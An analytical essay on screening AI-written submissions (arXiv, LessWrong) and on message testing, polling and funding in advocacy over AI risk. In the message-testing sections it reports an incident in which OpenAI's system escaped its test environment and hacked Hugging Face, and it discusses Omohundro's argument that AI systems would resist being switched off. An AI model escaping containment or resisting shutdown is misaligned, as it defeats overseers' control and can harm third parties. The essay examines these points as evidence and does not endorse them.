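arXiv still lets authors use AI, but in May 2026 it added a one-year ban for those who submit AI output they plainly haven't checked. The evidence can be a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or, as CERN Courier (2026) reports, a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. After the ban, their papers need peer review before arXiv accepts them.

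Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, argued in a post quoted by 404 Media that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is reasonable, but the absence of fake references is only weak evidence that a paper was written carefully. If a fifth of careless papers contained one and no careful paper did, finding none would lower the odds that a paper was careless by only 20%. A persuader can also remove fake references about as easily as a moderator can find them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban.

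Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited how much each author could submit while it improves its moderation. The limit is two papers a month, according to Gooding (2026), so one person would need 30 years to submit the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released five days later. The limit restricts how many attempts each author gets, regardless of a paper's origin or merits. The decision has intensified the debate about how to protect the scientific literature, according to Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*.

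LessWrong restricts AI writing more directly. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could at first use AI if they verified everything and avoided its typical style, a rule that in practice banned most AI writing. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, published in 2026, requires them to put AI-written or heavily AI-edited text in labeled blocks. A program rejects posts if the text outside those blocks looks too much like AI writing. Writers may still use AI for research and light editing.

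LessWrong's stated reason for its policy is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author thinks. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a sentence that an AI wrote, the author may turn out not to be confident of it. Readers would need this testimony less if they could check every claim themselves, so LessWrong is assuming that they often can't or don't.

### What the filters reject

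A commenter on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* objected that he would want to read an AI-written post if it passed every quality check. The reply was that this might be right in theory, but that people who can't write well usually can't recognize good writing either, and the AI-written posts LessWrong receives are much worse on average.

A filter that excludes AI posts can be worth having even though people who submit good ones have a fair complaint. Suppose moderators have time to check 100 posts a month. They receive 100 posts by people, of which 30 are good, and 1,000 by AI, of which 20 are good. If they check 100 at random, they will find four or five good ones on average. If they exclude the AI posts, they will find all 30 good human posts but miss the 20 good AI posts. If AI posts became as good on average as human ones, excluding them would no longer help the moderators find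 good work.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda raised a version of this complaint. He dictates drafts, has an AI model turn them into prose and edits the result, and he feared the policy would force him to label several popular posts as AI-written. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had not flagged them. But when he suggested letting authors declare they stood by a text as if they had written it, a moderator said he didn't trust people to make that call, "especially as LLMs get smarter and more persuasive". Even experienced users had misjudged it. The moderator offered to look at individual cases before publication, which would let some good posts through but require some of the checking the filter was meant to avoid.

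A site could avoid rejecting good AI-written work by letting authors supply a quick way to check it. An AI-written theorem with a Lean proof takes a moderator little time to check, so excluding it because an AI wrote it would gain almost nothing.

### Claims that resist division

Many claims cannot be checked this way. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments and claims whose evidence is unavailable from their guarantees. They also point out that checking a source does not show whether the source is correct.

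A forecast can be bad even if its data and arithmetic pass every check, because the step from past to future depends on judgment. A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event happens, that favors a forecast of 70% over one of 50% by only 1.4 to 1. If 70% was the right figure each time, a judge would need about 36 similar forecasts, on average, for the outcomes to favor 70% over 50% by 20 to 1.

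Arguments that depend on value judgments can be only partly checked. Someone deciding whether to ban glyphosate could check the estimates of cancer cases and lost crops separately, but no check would establish how much lost farm income outweighs one case of cancer. Dividing the argument still helps, because it shows them which parts they have to decide for themselves.

The claim that nothing was left out is hard to check for another reason. The schedule determined every requirement, so the organizer could list them all. Nobody can derive a list of all the relevant studies from a toxicology review. If its authors supply the list, every item may pass even though the damaging studies are missing. arXiv's 2025 rule covers both kinds of paper, since position papers often depend on values and review articles on completeness. Asking for peer review is more reasonable for these papers than for a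 theorem, because a specialist may notice what is missing.

Someone else can sometimes make the list in advance. Registers of clinical trials record many studies before anyone knows the results, which is how Oostrom could tell that most of the antidepressant trials she wanted to compare had no available results. If a drug company claims to have reported everything, a reader can use a register to check that claim trial by trial, at least for the trials the company registered.

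## Message testing and advocacy on AI risk

Message testing means trying versions of a message on sample audiences and using the one that moves them most. No register lists the messages that political campaigns test and drop, but several groups that warn about AI, and a firm that advises AI companies, have published results from message testing. These results help readers work out which arguments about AI are older than the tests and which ones campaigners chose because they persuade.

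### What people who warn about AI have tested

In 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, a small group that wanted a moratorium on advances in AI, tested its messages on a tiny budget. Nik reported $2,073.24 in its account in *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*. He was looking for narratives that would convince survey respondents that a moratorium was needed, and the group was running a trial radio ad in Cairns, Australia. Another newsletter, *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, describes a search for a phrase to replace "God-like AI", which older people had responded to badly. No phrase with a similar meaning scored higher on both agreement and concern.

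A larger test followed in October 2025, when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tried 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction did worst. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, a communications agency. They advise campaigners to lead with jobs and children, because they expect this to create public demand for measures against AI's risks in general.

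The paper's abstract says that the extinction message did worst in every demographic group, but in the results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Respondents compared the messages with each other, so the method can't show whether any of them, including the one that came last, changed anyone's mind.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests of two arguments for worrying about an AI catastrophe. Members of a focus group turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. In July 2026 the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Then the full story came out of how OpenAI's AI system had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August the researchers replaced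 the executives' warnings with this incident, and they report that it had "a sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem plausible.

Engagious does not name a client or give the number of participants. The August script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not be the only reason it did better. Participants found the claims in an optimistic script about AI weak, but the team may have chosen a poor script for the other side.

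Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) goes furthest in selecting messages for their effect on voters. The firm analyzed experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and scored each by how much it raised support for Democrats. Populist messages about AI scored higher than messages on other topics. The report's example script opens with a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, but names no source. ITIF, a think tank with technology companies among its funders, replies in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the figure has no credible basis. Readers don't have to trust ITIF on this, because anyone who knows of a credible source for the projection can cite it. Blue Rose's scores measured only the effect on voters, so a video would not have scored lower just because a claim in it was false.

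ITIF also complains that Blue Rose emphasized the 69% of Americans who expect an AI smarter than humans to be mostly harmful over the near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's development. Blue Rose published both results. On a third question, about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. Campaigners on either side could cite accurate figures from these results to support their case.

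Slanted polls don't seem to explain the worry about AI. Roser (2026) compared five high-quality surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Wording affected the results, and 37% chose a middle answer when the Pew Research Center offered one, but all five surveys found more people negative about AI than positive. Blue Rose's 44% to 41% result is a narrow exception.

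### Tests and paid messages from the industry's side

Companies that want the public to like AI can buy the same kind of research. The consultancy FGS Global surveyed 7,052 people in seven countries to help AI businesses influence the debate. Its *Radar Pulse* reports that 37% became more positive after hearing about AI's practical benefits, including 46% of those in the United States. FGS concludes that the public can be persuaded, but its summary doesn't report how many people became more negative or how a group that heard nothing would have answered. FGS also found that arguments about geopolitical competition were "not resonating".

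Groups on both sides of the AI risk debate pay popular video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, which campaigns on the danger of extinction, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Build American AI, a nonprofit that favors light regulation, offered influencers $5,000 per video for scripted warnings about Chinese AI, according to a Wired investigation described in doc.surf's *Leading the Future*.

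Build American AI belongs to a network led by Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Leading the Future and its rivals. Further figures are in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Axios, 2026), and *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (Associated Press, 2026).

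| Group | What it wants | Who is behind it | Money | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One national framework, light regulation | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | $125 million raised in late 2025, by its own count | HR NEWS |
| Build American AI | The same | Donors it need not disclose | About $50 million in hand in August 2026 | Axios |
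| Meta's two committees | Friendly candidates in state elections | Meta | $65 million planned | Los Angeles Times |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | Anthropic, among others | $20 million pledged by Anthropic | Los Angeles Times |
| Tomorrow Together | New limits on AI and data centers | Democratic organizers | $6.5 million spent on the midterms | Associated Press |

These sums mix money raised, planned and spent, so they can't be fairly totaled, but the industry's side plainly had more. It did not always use the money to argue about AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Leading the Future planned ads on whatever mattered to voters, even if they never mentioned AI, and NBC News found its opponents using the same tactic. One of Leading the Future's ads attacked Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, for having worked at the data company Palantir, although a Palantir co-founder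 is among the super PAC's backers. Current and former employees called the ad highly deceptive, according to Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* (2026). Such ads contain no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, so adjusting for the sponsor's bias can't make them useful on that question.

### Motives for warning and for reassuring

Critics see a commercial motive in AI companies' warnings as well as their reassurances. When Anthropic limited access to its cybersecurity tool Mythos, saying it was too powerful, Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* notes that OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that talk of extinction helped companies avoid binding rules. It points out that the president of the European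 Commission repeated their warning in 2023, praised voluntary rules in the same speech and later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This is some evidence for the claim, but she may have had other reasons.

The motive for reassuring people about AI is simpler, since Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars invested in AI companies. The public already seems to take that motive into account. In Blue Rose's survey, 67% distrusted leaders who say AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 26% trusted them.

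A motive that could explain any statement makes each statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't show which ones are false. Suppose a company would issue a public warning 80% of the time if its product were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings attract attention. The warning then raises the probability of danger from 50% to only 57%. A warning that cost the company sales would be stronger evidence, because a company with a safe product would have less reason to issue it.

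### The case against the campaigners

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that fear of AI is due in large part to organized campaigning. According to a summary of her work in the newsletter Ben's Bites, she reports that safety groups tested narratives on people of different ages, sexes and parties, and found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. In Techdirt's *2024*, she describes a top-down movement that depends heavily on a few billionaires, mainly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.

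The forecaster Nuño Sempere is concerned with an earlier stage, when people come up with the arguments. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he observes that a capable community has put a lot of work into arguments for the risk, and nobody has put comparable work into arguments against it. This imbalance could mislead a newcomer even if everyone involved were honest and had never tested a message.

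Suppose a judge accepts 60% of arguments for true claims and 10% of arguments for false ones. Campaigners produce 20 arguments that AI poses a serious risk, and skeptics produce two that it doesn't. If there is no serious risk, the judge will accept on average two arguments for the risk and 1.2 against it, so counting the accepted arguments would favor the wrong side. A judge who didn't know how many arguments each side had tried couldn't tell that only a tenth of the campaigners' arguments had passed.

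Together, these points make a serious case. A few donors pay people to look for arguments on one side, campaigners test those arguments, and the public hears the ones that test best. On this view, people should expect the case for AI risk to sound convincing whether or not it is true.

### What the campaigners can answer

Much of the imbalance arises innocently, because people who think a danger is negligible usually work on something else, just as the unconvinced listeners drop out in Trammell's model. This would happen whether or not the danger was real, so the number of arguments is a poor guide, but the imbalance isn't evidence that the risk is small. Funding from a few donors doesn't show that the people they pay are wrong either, though a reader should not count 50 researchers with the same funder as 50 independent opinions.

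The absence of a decisive refutation supports campaigners' claims about AI risk less than it seems to. Campaigners can argue that they now have rich opponents, and that companies with billions at stake would surely like to publish such a refutation if it existed. But the industry's committees have found it useful to advertise on other subjects, and a refutation would draw attention to the danger. Some of the executives who could pay for one also believe in the risk, or at least say they do.

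Some campaigners reject leading with whatever message tests best. PauseAI's *Communication strategy* rules out hiding, for tactical reasons, how worried its members are, and forbids spreading unverified claims. It also lists narratives to promote, one of which calls AI models "digital brains", so PauseAI still chooses its words for effect. Manifund's *Common Signals*, a funding proposal for new message tests, says that finding no difference between audiences would be worth publishing.

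Weiss-Blatt considers the content of arguments as well as their source. A recent issue of her newsletter, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, discusses a review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI and the assumptions behind them. If the review correctly identifies a weak assumption, that weakens the argument regardless of who funded the argument.

### Wording, arguments and claims

How much a test should count against an argument depends on what the testers were choosing between. The Campaign for AI Safety compared phrases. A reader can correct for the choice of phrase by restating the argument in plain words and checking whether it still seems convincing, since a claim about "God-like AI" needs the same evidence as one about "very capable AI."

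Engagious replaced one argument with another, and restating the new one in plain words doesn't undo that. If a campaign knows which of two independent arguments the invented judge will accept, and presents that one, the judge's acceptance multiplies the odds by 4.4 instead of 6, a small discount. But the Hugging Face break-in was a public event, so someone who was already following the news would have learned about it without the campaign. That reader has no reason to discount the incident itself, only the suggestion that it foreshadows a catastrophe.

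Trippenbach and colleagues compared different claims. A person who worries about AI's effect on jobs has learned almost nothing about extinction, so choosing to talk about jobs does not distort the evidence about extinction. But it may lead people to support a policy for reasons that don't justify it. Engagious recommends opening with current problems, such as harm to children, and ending with a list of regulations that includes stronger export controls on AI chips. A parent convinced only that chatbots harm children has little reason to want those controls, so she should ask which concern each measure addresses.

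None of these tests measured whether a claim was true. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after reading a three-minute article. That figure is no more evidence of danger than FGS's 37% is evidence of benefits. Similarly, the poor results for extinction messages are not evidence that extinction is unlikely. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes this point while advising campaigners to open with something else.

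That post also claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and credits the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, also cite its research but write that this concern has held steady at around 60%. Polls that ask different questions could produce both figures, but a reader who saw only one would think the trend was more settled than it is.

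If campaigners had picked their beliefs by testing them on the public, they would have dropped the belief that AI could cause extinction, because messages about extinction fail. But campaigners may still be a self-selected group. Trippenbach and colleagues say that people in AI safety are unusual in being moved to action by warnings of mortal danger. If so, campaigners come from the minority whom the argument persuades.

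### An argument from 2008

The date of an argument can show whether message testing produced it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves. A system can't achieve its goal if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that unless the goal gives it a reason to accept it. Omohundro published this about 15 years before the Campaign for AI Safety's surveys, so those surveys can't have created the argument. A reader who goes back to the paper also avoids any later polishing, and so has no reason to discount the argument for message testing.

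Other kinds of selection still call for an adjustment. People may have proposed five arguments for the danger of advanced AI, and this one may have become well known because it was the most convincing. In that case, passing the invented judge's test multiplies the odds by 2.4 instead of 6. Sempere's point about effort also matters. In the earlier example, surviving ten informed critics multiplied an argument's odds by 21, but if only two critics had looked, the factor would be 1.8.

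Ignoring both problems would mean multiplying the odds by 6 and then by 21, which raises the probability of a claim from 10% to 93%. Allowing for both reduces the multipliers to 2.4 and 1.8, and the final probability to 33%. The numbers are invented, and the argument has surely had more than two informed critics since 2008. But the example shows that a large discount can remain after ruling out message testing, and that much of it comes from the shortage of critics.

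The discount should be larger for some steps than for others. A reader can check almost everything in the step from having a goal to having a reason to avoid being switched off. Missing counterarguments would matter for the factual questions, which are whether real systems pursue goals in this way, whether training can make them accept being switched off, and whether people could stop one that resisted. The Hugging Face incident is slightly relevant to these questions because it shows that an AI system can break out of a test environment, but it doesn't show that one would resist being switched off or succeed in resisting.

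### An argument from the industry

In Newsmax's *Voters Wary of AI, Crypto as Super PACs Surge* (2026), Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt says a national framework will stop "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" from harming America's chances in the AI race with China. This argument deserves the same treatment as Omohundro's.

Its main parts are also older than the campaign. American companies complained about conflicting state privacy laws before anyone proposed to regulate chatbots, and talk of a technology race with China is not new either. Public message testing probably didn't select the combination, since FGS found that arguments about the race aren't persuasive. They may appeal more to other audiences. Some conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, although most of those men supported a binding international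 agreement. President Trump has also called for a single federal standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing uniform national policy* (2025).

The word "patchwork" is persuasive in itself, so it helps to restate the argument without it: states have passed different laws, complying with them slows American developers, and China benefits from the delay. Anyone can read the laws and see whether they conflict or merely differ. If they only differ, a company can often follow the strictest one everywhere. The cost of compliance is harder to check because companies hold the figures and gain from high estimates, much as Monsanto held the studies behind the glyphosate review, so it is worth looking for an estimate from someone without a stake. The claim that China benefits from the delay is a forecast.

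Even if every step held, the argument would support a single national law, which could be strict or light. Leading the Future wants a light one, which needs a separate argument. There is the same gap between harm to children and export controls on chips. Voters seem to notice the difference. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, which campaigns for AI safety, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Overriding state laws was the least popular idea it tested. This poll needs the same caution as FGS's, and it can't show whether the policies voters prefer are wise.

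Unlike Omohundro's early case, the industry's argument has had motivated opponents from the start. State lawmakers and groups funded by Anthropic have reasons to look for its flaws, so a reader can find the best objections more easily and has less need to guess what critics would have found if they had looked.

### How far to defer to prominent voices

Few people can check all these steps, so many rely on well-known figures, as Engagious invited them to do in its first script. Yudkowsky, who devised the story of the sealed boxes, is one of the people most responsible for developing and spreading the arguments for AI risk. He thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and people who share some of his concern have debated how much weight his estimate deserves.

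One critic argued that Yudkowsky has made dramatic and overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity within about a decade. The critic later admitted that he had used the first examples that came to mind and should have said so at the start. The critic's list was therefore filtered evidence too. To judge Yudkowsky's record, a reader would also need to know how often he had been right.

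A defender of Yudkowsky replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that many people have clean records only because they never made a large claim. He agreed there is a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident, but thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. The critic answered that the probability matters too, because people choosing careers or making grants should act differently on a 5% risk than on a 99% one.

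Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments, but it doesn't make his probabilities reliable. For probabilities, a reader should prefer people whose past forecasts came true about as often as they said they would. Similarly, executives such as Altman and Amodei know things about their systems that outsiders don't, so what they disclose is worth checking, but their companies stand to gain or lose from the probabilities they announce.
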